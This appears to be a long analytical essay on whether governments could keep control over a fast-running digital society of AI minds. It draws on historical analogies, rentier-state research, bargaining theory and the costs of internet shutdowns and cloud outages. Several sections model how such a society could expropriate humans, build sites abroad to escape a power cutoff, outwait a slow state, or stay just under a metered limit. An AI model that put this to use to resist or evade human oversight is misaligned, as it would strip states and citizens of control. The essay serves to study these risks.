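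How far economic dependence constrains a state therefore depends largely on whether the digital society acts as one. If it consists of a thousand firms that compete for customers, a government can cut off one of them and buy from the others. If they all stop work together, the government loses all their services at once. Fast minds would probably find it easier to coordinate, because they could hold years of negotiations in a day, although they would also have more time to fall out.

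### What happened to the landowners

People who expect humans to stay in charge often point out that humans would begin with all the property. Bryan Caplan, in his exchange with Hanson at Econlib, asked whether anyone should pity the majority shareholders of General Motors because they don't assemble the cars. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has a historical answer, which Kulveit and colleagues cite. When the industrial revolution began, England's landed aristocrats held the most important kind of capital and dominated politics. Industry needed land and money, and they had both, yet within a century or two they had lost most of their relative power to entrepreneurs.

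Millidge gives several reasons why landowning families lost economic power during industrialization. The capital that mattered changed from farmland to factories and railways, and much of the growth went to new firms in which the old families had no shares. Landlords had been good at collecting rent from farmers because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. They didn't know what a factory on the same field might earn, so they charged too little and the industrialist kept the difference. Even families that invested in industry had limited control over it, because managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do.

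Small losses of this kind compound. For example, if each monthly doubling of Hanson's economy counts as one round of investment and the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round, they still hold 79% of everything after two years. If they lose 10% a round, they end up with 8%, and if they lose 50%, they fall below 1% in seven months. Millidge suspects that established owners today capture less than half of new value, which is closer to the last case. The owners who end up with 8% would still be over a million times richer than when they started, because the economy would have doubled 24 times, but they could be outvoted on everything.

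The analogy with the nobility is about relative power, so it holds even though some descendants of the nobility are still wealthy. A duke with a large fortune no longer decides who sits in Parliament. Wealthy descendants may also seem more common than they are, because people notice the families that kept their estates more than those that lost them to revolution or land reform.

A better objection is that AI systems could be loyal to their owners, whereas the industrialists who worked with the aristocrats wanted to get rich themselves. If the aristocrats had owned 90% of the capital, and 90% of the industrialists and workers had cared only about making them richer, their share would have held steady because the people working for them would have kept none of the gains. The same would be true of human owners whose AI systems were completely loyal and as productive as any others. These owners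 would also know what their managers knew, because the managers would tell them. I find no flaw in the logic, but it requires loyal systems to cost no more than others, and it doesn't apply to emulated people, who would have interests of their own.

The analogy is weakest when applied to states, because the landowners lost power but the state they had dominated did not. Industrial governments taxed, schooled and policed their people far more thoroughly than earlier ones had. Millidge himself expects human political power to last longer than human economic power. Unlike a landlord, a state also has no competitors within its own borders. Millidge thinks that even a cartel of landlords would have set the wrong rents, because it could not tell what a factory site was worth. A finance ministry would know just as little about the value of another megawatt to a digital society, but it could auction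 the megawatt, as governments already auction radio frequencies, and the bids would reveal the price as long as the bidders really competed.

### A thousand years of politics in one year

A digital society that respects human property today may stop doing so after many subjective generations. Caplan uses this reasoning at Econlib to estimate a roughly 40% risk of expropriation per calendar year. If 100 generations pass in a year and each has a 99.5% chance of respecting human property, the chance that all of them do is only about 61%.

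The result depends heavily on the number of generations. Caplan's 100 generations in a calendar year would need a speed ratio of about 2,500. At Hanson's typical ratio of 1,000, a year contains 40 generations of 25 years each, and the risk falls to 18%, which would still be too high for anyone planning a retirement.

Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He replied that he had called survival only "a reasonable hope", which is "quite different from 'don't worry'", and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two that the era lasts. Caplan answered that, in that case, humans would probably be wiped out one year into the era, and asked what was wrong with the argument. His claim is stronger than his own calculation supports, because there the risk passes 50% only in the second year, and people lose their property but not necessarily their lives.

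Hanson has some reason for hope, because ems may hesitate to rob humans if both rely on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if many ems still have human friends and relatives. An em that voted to cancel human-owned shares would weaken the rule that protects its own shares. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about states becoming too entangled with the digital economy to separate from it, but the same entanglement may also keep the digital economy from separating from the state. Humans are protected only while the systems stay connected, and a society that experiences centuries in a few months has plenty of time to build separate ones.

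Caplan's calculation also assumes that opportunities for expropriation multiply with subjective time. They would for some property, such as the investments that Hanson's retired humans live on. These are entries in computers, and a rule change could wipe them out in a second. But seizing a farm or a power station requires people or robots to go there, and they move at ordinary speed. This gives a state some time to respond, at least where its own police still control access to the site.

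Bostrom and Shulman conclude from the same compression of history that human security requires "ultra-stable" peace and protection of people's livelihoods. If 100 digital generations pass in a calendar year, keeping the risk of expropriation to 1% a year would require a risk of about one in 10,000 per generation. A 99% chance of avoiding expropriation throughout an 80-year human life would require a risk of about one in 800,000 per generation. No human institution has existed for long enough to show whether this is possible. After one year, a treaty between a state and a digital society would be older in digital generations than Magna Carta is in British ones, and the digital society might have no members who remembered signing it.

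### Companies that govern their own space

Ian Bremmer thought in 2021 that something like nominal sovereignty had already begun. In his summary for GZERO Media, he wrote that the largest technology companies exercise sovereignty over digital space because they design it and set its rules. His main example was the aftermath of the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, when Facebook and Twitter quickly banned President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network that rioters had used. Bremmer thought Congress and the courts were powerless to respond. He also noted that Microsoft, not the National Security Agency, had discovered Russian hackers inside US government agencies.

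These cases show that companies can act faster than governments and that governments rely on them, but they are weaker evidence that the companies rule. Trump became president again four years later, and Facebook's parent company paid $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the ban. Bremmer also conceded that the servers, data centers, money and people behind digital space are all in some state's territory, which gives governments ways to constrain the companies if they are able and willing to use them.

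After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. That year Musk refused a Ukrainian request to provide coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk at first said that Musk had switched the service off during the attack, but Isaacson later corrected this to say that the area had no coverage and Musk had declined to turn it on. In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a shutdown in parts of Ukraine during a 2022 counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

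On either account, a private citizen in another country helped decide where a recognized state could fight. Ukraine had the terminals on its own soil, but they were useless without satellites that it could neither reach nor replace. The United States licensed SpaceX and was one of its biggest customers, so it could have put pressure on Musk in ways that Ukraine could not.

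## The case that states and digital operators merge

Two years after refusing Ukraine's request for Starlink coverage near Crimea, Elon Musk spent nearly $300 million to help Donald Trump return to the presidency. By early 2025 he was cutting federal agencies for Trump while still running SpaceX, which sold launches to the government. If the government had threatened to restrict SpaceX then, it would have been threatening one of the president's closest advisers.

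Some writers think that states and digital operators (whoever owns or runs the data centers and the software in them) are merging in this way more generally. The two previous arguments assume that the government and the digital society are separate, and concern whether the government would dare to cut the power. If the same people have interests on both sides, they have little reason to cut it, and who belongs to the partnership matters more than whether the government would dare.

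### From escaping the state to capturing it

In 2021, Ian Bremmer treated technology companies as rivals of states, but he revised that view four years later in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*. He had once described Musk and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen as believing that technology could make governments obsolete, but now thought they were trying to capture the American state. He argued that AI and other advanced technologies cannot grow without state support, and that rivalry between great powers had raised the rewards of holding or influencing public office. In China, by contrast, the state had brought its technology companies under control and made them serve the Communist Party's goals.

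Bremmer calls the American development a "fusion" of state and technological power. He expects the American and Chinese systems to have similar results for ordinary people, with less transparency and fewer checks on those in charge. But the two systems are opposites in who has effective control. A Chinese company that follows the party's orders supports the view that states stay in charge, while an American company that writes its own regulations supports the view that state sovereignty becomes nominal.

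The American example also changed soon after Bremmer described it. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and quarreled with Trump in public a few days later. Trump suggested canceling the government's contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carried NASA's astronauts. Neither man carried out his threat. Each still had something the other needed, so the state and the company had kept bargaining even while the two men were partners.

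### Governments that build with chosen companies

In *Digital Disintegration* (2025), Stephen Weymouth, a political economist at Georgetown University, describes such partnerships from the governments' side. He calls the leading AI companies "digital warlords" because they control things governments need and set the terms of access. Nvidia, for example, owns the programming interface that has become the standard for AI development.

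Governments often both restrict these companies and work with them, forming what Weymouth calls techno-blocs, in which selected states and companies share the inputs to AI and keep others out. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates wanted Nvidia's best chips, which American export rules had put largely out of its reach. To get them, it agreed to adopt American security standards and offered to finance infrastructure and supply cheap energy. The deal includes a large computing campus in Abu Dhabi that American cloud companies will operate with the Emirati firm G42.

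A digital society on that campus would depend on the Emirates for land and electricity, on the United States for new chips, and on the companies for the staff who keep the machines working. Any of them could seriously harm it, but would also hurt its partners by doing so. The Emirati government probably could not cut the power for long without the US government objecting.

Weymouth stops short of calling this a merger. He thinks governments may contain or co-opt the companies, but that the companies remain independent centers of power. His claim that they operate beyond the reach of domestic regulation is harder to accept, since he also describes how Washington decided which countries could buy Nvidia's best chips. He gives examples of deals but does not count how often each side prevailed, so his essay is better evidence that blocs are forming than of who controls them.

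### When a government no longer needs its citizens' money

A partnership of officials and operators might have little reason to share power with anyone else. The theory of the rentier state, which developed from the study of oil politics, explains why. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) defines rent as income from owning a resource, as opposed to wages or the profits of an enterprise. In a rentier state, rent dominates the economy and comes from abroad, only a few people generate it, and the government receives most of it.

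The Arab oil states fitted this closely. Oil brought in more than 90% of their governments' revenue but employed no more than 2 or 3% of the workforce. The governments had little need to tax people, and Beblawi thought people who pay almost no tax demand much less say in politics. Governments bought support by handing out jobs and land. Kuwait's ruler, for instance, had the state buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to its market value.

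Beblawi also noticed that public office and private business overlapped. Ministers sometimes set up companies in the names of their sons or brothers, and foreign firms found it hard to deal with the bureaucracy without a local partner. He expected a small group with so much economic power either to seize political power too or to lose the rent to the politicians. Bremmer's description of America seems to match the first outcome, and his description of China the second.

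Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI to have the same effect as revenue from oil, and it could do so quickly. Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year from its people and $10 billion from digital operators. If the digital economy doubles every month, as in Hanson's scenario, and tax receipts from it keep pace, then after six months the operators are paying at a rate of $640 billion a year. The people's share of revenue has fallen from 91% to about 14%, though they still pay the same taxes and can still vote.

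The government might still control every substation, and its officials could win concessions by threatening to cut off the operators' electricity. But they could use this leverage to get a larger payment for themselves as easily as to get a law the public wants. Physical control could therefore last as long as its supporters expect without benefiting most of the population.

Citizens would not necessarily be poor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also uses the rentier comparison, but it exaggerates in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Beblawi described public services in the oil states as free or very cheap, usually adequate and sometimes excellent. Hanson's retired humans could similarly live in comfort while depending on decisions they have no part in.

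The comparison is weaker under Beblawi's own definition. He insisted that the rent must come from abroad, because rent from inside a country needs a productive class there to pay it. A digital society can also bargain with the state, which oil cannot do. If governments listen to whoever pays for them, officials who no longer need citizens' taxes will be freer of the public but will start listening to the operators, or to the digital minds themselves if they control their own earnings. The minds might even revive the old demand for representation in return for taxes.

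### Does oil really keep autocrats in power?

Norway, Canada and the United States are large oil producers and have remained democracies. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed the link more generally. They argued that comparisons between countries mislead because oil states may differ from others in lasting ways unrelated to oil. When they instead followed countries over long periods, with data going back to 1800, they found that greater reliance on resources was not associated with more authoritarian government, and in many of their tests it was associated with less.

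Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production moved to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil production did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. The difference is fivefold if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as oil countries.

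They attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, almost all the oil exporters of the developing world nationalized the companies' assets, and governments began to collect the rents themselves. Most of the years that Haber and Menaldo studied came before nationalization, when rulers had little or no oil income to spend.

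I find this explanation persuasive, but the timing alone cannot prove it because much else changed around 1980. Ross, who is a party to the dispute, reviews the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013). He finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable, though he acknowledges unresolved puzzles.

The finding suggests that a state could win control over digital companies without its citizens benefiting. The governments that took over the oil fields defeated some of the largest companies in the world, but in the decades that followed, people in oil-producing autocracies were less likely than people in other autocracies to gain a democratic government.

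But the research is mainly about whether autocracies become democracies, not whether established democracies fail when they grow rich from a resource. Norway is no exception to the finding, because it was a democracy long before it found oil. This should somewhat reassure people in democracies with many data centers. However, Kulveit and colleagues worry about states that can do without human labor, which no oil state has ever been able to do. Norwegians still staff their country's hospitals, army and tax office, and even the Gulf monarchies need workers, though many come from abroad.

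### A request to stop work

In late 2026 the American government and the country's leading AI companies cooperated in a way that makes it hard to tell who was in command. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had reported this to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings.

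The statement announced no pause in research, and it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, cited two unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported the request but said it was unclear whether every company had complied.

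If the sources are right, the companies gave up something valuable. The pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when Chinese models were by some estimates only 90 days behind American ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research. None of the reports mentions a threat to anyone's chips or electricity.

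One explanation is that a request from the NSA is effectively an order. VandeHei reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, though he does not name the models or the legal authority. A company that expects to need approval for its next model has a good reason to agree. Another explanation is that both sides wanted the same thing, since no AI company wants to be blamed for the collapse of online banking. The government also depended on the companies to tell it about the weaknesses. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the two sides then issued coordinated statements to calm the public, and quotes the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, calling their cooperation "essential".

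Two measures the NSA is considering would bring the state and AI companies closer together. According to Geo News, the agency is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and requiring that it see important findings first. The company would still pay a researcher with a clearance, but the researcher could do the job only with the government's permission. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

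Such arrangements appeal to a slow state because an agency can make a request in an afternoon, while Congress might take a year to pass a law. But the public learns only afterward, if at all, what its government asked for and what it offered in return. The arrangements also don't cover foreign companies. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that those companies would do the research that American ones could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

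All of these partners are human, or at least led by humans. Even if officials and executives agreed on everything, they would be slow compared with digital minds running at 1,000 times human speed, and their agreement would not bind those minds unless someone could enforce it. A merger could therefore settle the dispute between state and company but leave the fast digital society ungoverned.

### Where the three views part

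The three views disagree about facts as well as politics. If a state can withstand the effects of a cutoff, its threats are credible and its physical leverage is real. If it cannot, those who expect states to be sovereign in name only are probably right, unless the officials who would order the cutoff can protect themselves from its effects.

A state also has to be able to run the infrastructure it controls. Soldiers can occupy a data center in an hour, but if only the operators know how to run it, the government will need them as partners even after taking their property. If the digital economy can leave, the state may end up with empty buildings. Operators that cannot leave are in a weaker position, more like that of the Chinese companies Bremmer describes.

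A state's need for investment may weaken its leverage over digital operators before any confrontation begins. To attract data centers, a government may promise cheap power and light regulation, then find that it has given up the controls it was counting on.

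## Whether a state could afford to cut off a digital economy

In September 2026 Mohammad Hafez Hakami, an Iranian deputy minister of communications, said publicly that if the Starlink terminals Iranians had been buying became widespread, the government could no longer shut down the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, pointed out that a power cut would also stop banks, hospitals, water pumps and the government's own work, and that terminals with batteries might stay online anyway. The lab interpreted the statement as an attempt to discourage people from buying terminals.

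Iran's government can clearly black out the country, but people doubt that it would. A digital society would likewise doubt that a host state would carry out a threat to cut its power.

### Why a ruinous threat may fail

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained the difficulty with threats that would hurt whoever carried them out. A country that threatens to fight back if attacked would want to do so anyway. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour has no such incentive, because if the threat fails, striking only adds to its losses. A government that threatens to cut power to the digital minds that run its payment system is in the union's position. If the digital society withholds its taxes despite the threat, carrying it out would leave the government without a payment system and still short of revenue.

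A state that would lose twice as much as the digital society from a cutoff could still win if everyone knew that it was bound to act. Schelling notes that a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat may succeed if the other driver believes it. As he put it in *The Art of Commitment*, "it need not make a critical difference how much it would hurt you too". Emerson's comparison of each side's dependence is therefore incomplete.

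Schelling describes several ways to bind oneself in a negotiation, and fixing one's position in law suits slow states. Negotiating partners expect American diplomats to concede in the end if they are free to make the best deal they can, but not if a law fixes their position and Congress clearly will not meet in time to change it. Similarly, a parliament that needs a year to amend a statute cannot concede sooner, even if the digital side has spent many subjective years on its arguments.

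But the parliament must first pass the statute. Schelling thought the best defense against a threat is to do the forbidden thing before anyone makes the threat, since nothing is then left to deter. A digital society could move its reserves abroad while the bill is still in committee. Slowness therefore helps a state keep a commitment but makes it harder to commit in time.

### Cutting a little at a time

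Schelling suggested dividing a threat that is too big to believe into smaller ones. Ending all foreign aid to a country would so obviously hurt both sides that the recipient may not believe the threat. But a donor can credibly threaten to cut aid a little for each small misuse of funds, and after a few cuts the recipient will expect the next. Schelling also observed that landlords get tenants out more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force.

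He thought the same tactic had worked in June 1945, when French troops occupied part of northern Italy and said they would treat any Allied attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman stopped deliveries of American weapons and ammunition to the French army but let its food rations continue, and the troops left.

A state that hosts data centers can impose many small cuts. It could reduce a site's power by 2% for each week that taxes are overdue, or shut one site out of twenty. The digital society would probably drop its least valuable work first, so the early cuts would do little harm to either side. It might instead stop scheduling for hospitals to make ministers regret the cut, but then it too would be making a threat that is harmful to carry out.

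Delaying permits is even easier, because the state only has to do nothing. Schelling advises asking whether one party prefers things as they are, since that party may be able to win by being unavailable to negotiate. If an economy could double every month but cannot expand without new sites, a three-month delay leaves it an eighth of the size it would have been.

Governments that restrict the internet already favor partial measures. Internet Society (2026) found that India's shutdowns are almost all regional and often affect single districts. In 2025 Jordan blocked messaging apps around exam centers for no more than 90 minutes at a time, according to Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. Russia let users load only about the first 16 kilobytes of many Western websites, which made them useless without formally blocking them. (Top10VPN reviews tools for getting around such blocks,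 so it has a commercial interest in the subject.)

Schelling warns that gradual punishment works only if both the punishment and the act it should deter can be divided into small steps. Unpaid taxes build up week by week, so a state can respond with a slightly larger power cut each week. But a digital mind can copy itself to another country in a single act, and a 2% cut afterward does not bring it back. Schelling also points out that the threatened side can divide its own actions. If a state can respond only with a total blackout, a digital society can commit many small violations, none serious enough to justify one.

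### Who can better afford to wait

How much the digital society would concede depends partly on how much each side loses from delay. The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of this kind of bargaining in 1982, and *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains it. Two sides have to divide something worth 1, such as the gains from letting a digital society operate in a country. One side makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or makes a counteroffer after a delay. The talks can go on forever, but each side values its share less the later it comes. Neither side can bind itself in advance, so a threat counts only if the side making it would want to carry it out.

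Suppose that a share keeps a fraction d_S of its value to the state, and d_D of its value to the digital society, when it comes one round later. When the state makes the offer, it keeps x and must leave the society as much as the society could get by refusing and making the next offer. When the society makes the offer, it keeps y and has to satisfy the state in the same way:

1 − x = d_D × y

1 − y = d_S × x

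Solving these gives x = (1 − d_D) / (1 − d_S × d_D). As the delay between offers shrinks, it stops mattering who goes first, and the state's share approaches

r_D / (r_S + r_D)

where r_S and r_D are the yearly rates at which the state and the digital society discount the future. The more patient side gets more, and the two settle at once because both can work out where the talks would lead.

The following numbers are illustrative. If the digital economy would double every month, a dollar that arrives next month is worth half as much to it as a dollar it can invest today, which makes r_D about 8.3 a year. If the state discounts at 5% a year (r_S = 0.05), its share is 8.3 / (0.05 + 8.3), or about 99%. But if the dispute causes a crisis in which the government has a 50% chance of falling each week, and ministers care only about what they achieve in office, r_S rises to about 36 a year and the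 state's share drops to about 19%.

The state would get 99% only if the dispute stopped the digital economy from growing, as a refusal of permits might, and if the state had no way to earn the high returns itself. A digital society that could keep growing during the talks would lose much less by waiting. In Hanson's scenario, retired humans live on investments in the em economy. A government with similar investments would be as impatient as the ems, and with equal discount rates each side would get half.

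The state's 19% share depends on who would suffer if the government fell. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, distinguish impatience from the risk that negotiations break down. If a new government would continue the talks, only the current ministers bear that risk. If the government's fall would end the talks for good and leave both sides with nothing, the digital society bears it too. Adding 36 to both sides' rates in that case raises the state's share to about 55%. Ministers who might lose office could therefore gain by convincing the digital society that the opposition would shut it down.

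Rubinstein's formula also assumes that both sides reply equally fast, but a parliament would reply more slowly than a digital society. Suppose either side can accept an offer immediately, but the state needs 90 days to prepare a counteroffer and the society needs about two hours, a thousandth of that. By the same reasoning, the state's share becomes r_D / (1,000 × r_S + r_D), and it falls from 99% to about 14%. It falls because the state now has to wait three months each time it refuses an offer, while the society waits only two hours.

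This is a more direct danger for slow states than anything in the original formula, but it is fairly easy to remedy. With these discount rates, the state gets half if it replies within about two weeks, which is about 170 times the society's reply time. A parliament could meet that deadline by telling a negotiator in advance what to accept and offer, though it might have to let the negotiator depart from those instructions if something unexpected came up.

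### What each side loses while they argue

Discount rates measure how much each side dislikes waiting for a deal. They do not include what each side loses during the dispute, which Binmore and colleagues treat separately. In a strike, for example, the bargaining formula starts from what the workers and the firm each earn while the strike lasts, and divides only what an agreement would add to that.

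The digital society in the earlier example earns $10 billion a month and would keep $7 billion of it during a cutoff. The state gets $4 billion a month from the society and would keep $2 billion. Together they have $14 billion with an agreement and $9 billion without one, so an agreement adds $5 billion. If the state gets 99% of that $5 billion on top of the $2 billion it would keep anyway, it has about $7 billion a month. If it gets 19%, it has about $2.9 billion, which is less than the $4 billion it received before it started the dispute.

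If the society first builds enough sites abroad to keep $9 billion during a cutoff, an agreement adds only $3 billion, and even the patient state gets at most $5 billion. Both sides can therefore gain by preparing for a cutoff, even if it never happens.

By contrast, the option of leaving for good changes the outcome only if it is better than what a side would get by bargaining, according to Binmore and colleagues. In the first case, the digital society gets about $7 billion by bargaining with the patient state. If the society could earn $6 billion by moving abroad, the state could ignore this, but if it could earn $8 billion, the state would have to give it that much and settle for $6 billion itself.

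Small changes to the model can greatly change the result. Rubinstein found that if each side loses a fixed sum per week of delay instead of a percentage, the side with the smaller loss gets everything or nearly everything. Under that rule, the state would at first get almost all of the $5 billion, because it loses $2 billion a month while the society loses $3 billion. But once the society had its new sites and would lose only $1 billion a month, the state would get almost nothing.

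Neither side would know these numbers. A government cannot see how much fuel the digital society has stored or what it has arranged abroad, and each side has a reason to exaggerate how long it can last. This uncertainty is probably the most likely cause of a cutoff, because one side may have to try one to find out how long the other can last. Real disputes would also involve several parties, such as the state that exports the chips. Binmore and colleagues describe a three-player example, due to the economist Avner Shaked, in which any division can result if the players are patient enough.

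Even two well-informed sides may not settle immediately if they can choose how much to hurt each other while they negotiate. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* showed that such disputes can have many outcomes, including wasteful ones with long delays, even when both sides are fully rational. This describes a conflict between a state that can ration power from week to week and a society that can slow its services in return better than Rubinstein's original model does.

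These calculations all leave out the possibility that the digital society escapes during the talks. Each month may bring it closer to finishing a site abroad, so the state that looked patient in the formula could lose its leverage while it waits.

### Reserves, replacements and reaction time

A simpler test compares how long each side can last, using four periods of calendar time. Response time is how long the state needs to notice a problem, decide and act. Endurance time is how long the digital society can run on its own reserves after being cut off. Replacement time is how long it needs to obtain equivalent hardware and energy beyond the state's reach. Hold-out time is how long the state and its people can manage without the society's services.

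A cutoff hurts the digital society only if

replacement time > response time + endurance time

because the society can start looking for a replacement as soon as the trouble begins, and does not have to wait for the state to act. The state outlasts the society only if

hold-out time > endurance time

Suppose a digital society has all its data centers in one valley, with enough diesel for three days and no sites elsewhere. The government needs 60 days to act, and the society would need two years to build new sites abroad. The country has kept its old payment software and could manage for 30 days without the society's services. The cutoff passes both tests, because the society's diesel would run out by day 63, long before new sites were ready, and the state could endure the cutoff for longer than the society could.

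A few years later, the society has its own generators with 45 days of fuel and has reserved spare capacity abroad that it could move into within 90 days. The government still takes 60 days to respond, and the country can endure a cutoff no longer than before. Replacement now takes less time than the 105 days of response time and fuel combined, so a cutoff would no longer hurt the society, which could also outlast the state by two weeks. If the government halved its response time to 30 days, the combined time would fall to 75 days and a cutoff would hurt again, but the state would still give up first.

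Endurance time is harder to estimate than the other three. A society that slowed to a tenth of its usual speed might make three days of diesel last 30, enough to tie with the state in the first case. It could also save its minds to disk and stop entirely, which may worry the minds less than it worries a state that wants them back at work. How long they could endure would then depend on their debts, their competitors and whether anyone tampered with the disks.

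The difference in speed harms the state most in response time. *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, considers what happens when computers make some processes much faster than others, which he calls time compression. People may lose control because changes happen too fast to track, fast systems interact in unplanned ways, or parts of a system fall out of step. Speed can also widen the gap between those who have it and those who do not. At a speed ratio of 1,000, the digital society would experience the government's 60 days as 164 years, which it could use to look for capacity abroad, stockpile fuel and make itself harder to do without.

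Sandberg also notes that a fast decision may be bad because it rests on little data. The digital society could discuss the government's intentions for 164 subjective years, but it would get only 60 days' worth of news about them, or one daily newspaper every 2.7 subjective years. Generators and fuel trucks would also arrive at ordinary speed. A government could remove much of the digital society's advantage by keeping its plans secret until it acts, though this would be difficult for a democratic legislature.

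A state can also respond faster by deciding in advance what will trigger a cut. On May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically halted trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. A similar rule could reduce a data center's power as soon as meters showed that it was using more than its permit allowed.

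Schelling thought that a threat should leave as little room for judgment as possible, so such a rule would also be more credible. But the digital society would have centuries to study the rule and could stay just below its limit. The limit also has to be on something a meter can measure, and a false alarm would cut off hospitals just as a real one would.

### How long countries have managed without

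The best recent evidence on how long a state could hold out without its digital economy comes from Iran. The government cut off the internet on January 8, 2026, during mass protests, and again after the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, according to Cloudflare (2026). The second shutdown lasted 88 days. *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (Factnameh, 2026) reports that on April 12 Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated the direct damage at $30 million to $40 million a day, and up to $80 million including indirect damage. Independent Persian cites an estimate of about $3.3 billion in direct losses for the whole period. Iran produced very roughly $1 billion a day before the war, so even the higher daily figure is about 8% of output.

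Iran's government kept up its internet shutdown for nearly three months while at war, which counts against the claim that no state would dare to do so. But a national network kept running throughout, and special SIM cards gave senior officials access to the global internet, according to Associated Press' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). About 10 million Iranians had jobs that depended on being connected. Under pressure, the government extended access to some professions, and it offered a paid service called "Internet Pro" to groups such as technology companies and vetted merchants, according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026). Many small online businesses, including ones run by women in villages, failed.

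How long a state can hold out therefore depends on whose losses affect its decisions. The people who ordered Iran's shutdown stayed online, and they had shown in January that they would kill protesters. A government that voters could remove might have held out for only days. If the officials who can order a cutoff also have a private supply of the digital society's services, their threat is more credible, but the public bears the losses.

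Governments often shut down internet services, and Iran is an extreme case. Top10VPN counted 212 major government shutdowns in 28 countries in 2025 and estimated that they cost $19.7 billion, including $11.9 billion in Russia. The estimates come from a formula based on economic statistics, not from businesses' accounts. Top10VPN stops counting losses from a blocked social network after a year because it assumes that users have moved to other platforms and the harm has faded. If that assumption is right, people who get through the early period can hold out longer than the harm in the first weeks suggests, as long as substitutes exist.

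These governments mostly wanted to control information, not to make a supplier accept their terms, and many of their countries still had small digital economies. Accidental outages give a better idea of what richer countries would lose. On October 20, 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, disrupted about 70,000 organizations, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025). The monitoring firm Parametrix estimated that the failure cost American companies $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). The two critical phases lasted about ten hours in total and, by that estimate, cost about as much as two weeks of Iran's shutdown.

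One of the largest recent failures began outside a data center, in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages* cites a Parametrix estimate of $540 million to $1.08 billion in insured losses, with uninsured losses on top of that. Forrester's *Cloudflare’s Outage* roughly estimates that a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, cost the affected businesses over $250 million in total.

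In November 2026, a Microsoft outage disrupted businesses and government agencies worldwide (Deutscher, 2026, *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*). This and other recent outages cost the United States over $6 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). Those affected included police departments, schools and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). Cutting off one operator may therefore not be a mild first step, because other operators may depend on it.

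Few published estimates cover anything longer. The best known comes from a 2018 study by the insurance market Lloyd's and the modeling firm AIR. Verisk's *Failure of a Top Cloud Service Provider Could Cost US Economy* summarizes its finding that if a top cloud provider went offline in the United States for three to six days, the economy would lose about $15 billion, and likely between $11 billion and $19 billion. That was about 5 to 9% of what the country produced in that time. Businesses have since moved much more of their work to the cloud, so the same failure would presumably cost more now.

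Such losses are large, but governments have deliberately accepted larger ones. In the spring of 2020, British output fell by about a fifth when the government closed much of the economy to slow the Covid-19 pandemic, and most of the public supported the closure. However, people could still buy food, draw wages and see a doctor, and the government could borrow to replace lost incomes. Cutting off a digital society that ran payments and food deliveries could cause more trouble even if output fell much less. A state's hold-out time depends less on how much of the economy stops than on whether people can do without that part for a week.

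The outages also all ended because the companies' own engineers worked to fix them. CrowdStrike withdrew its update within hours, but technicians had to restart many computers by hand, and some businesses needed days to recover. A government that cut off a digital society would have to restore the country's services without that society's help, or persuade it to return to work.

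## Whether holding the hardware means being able to run it

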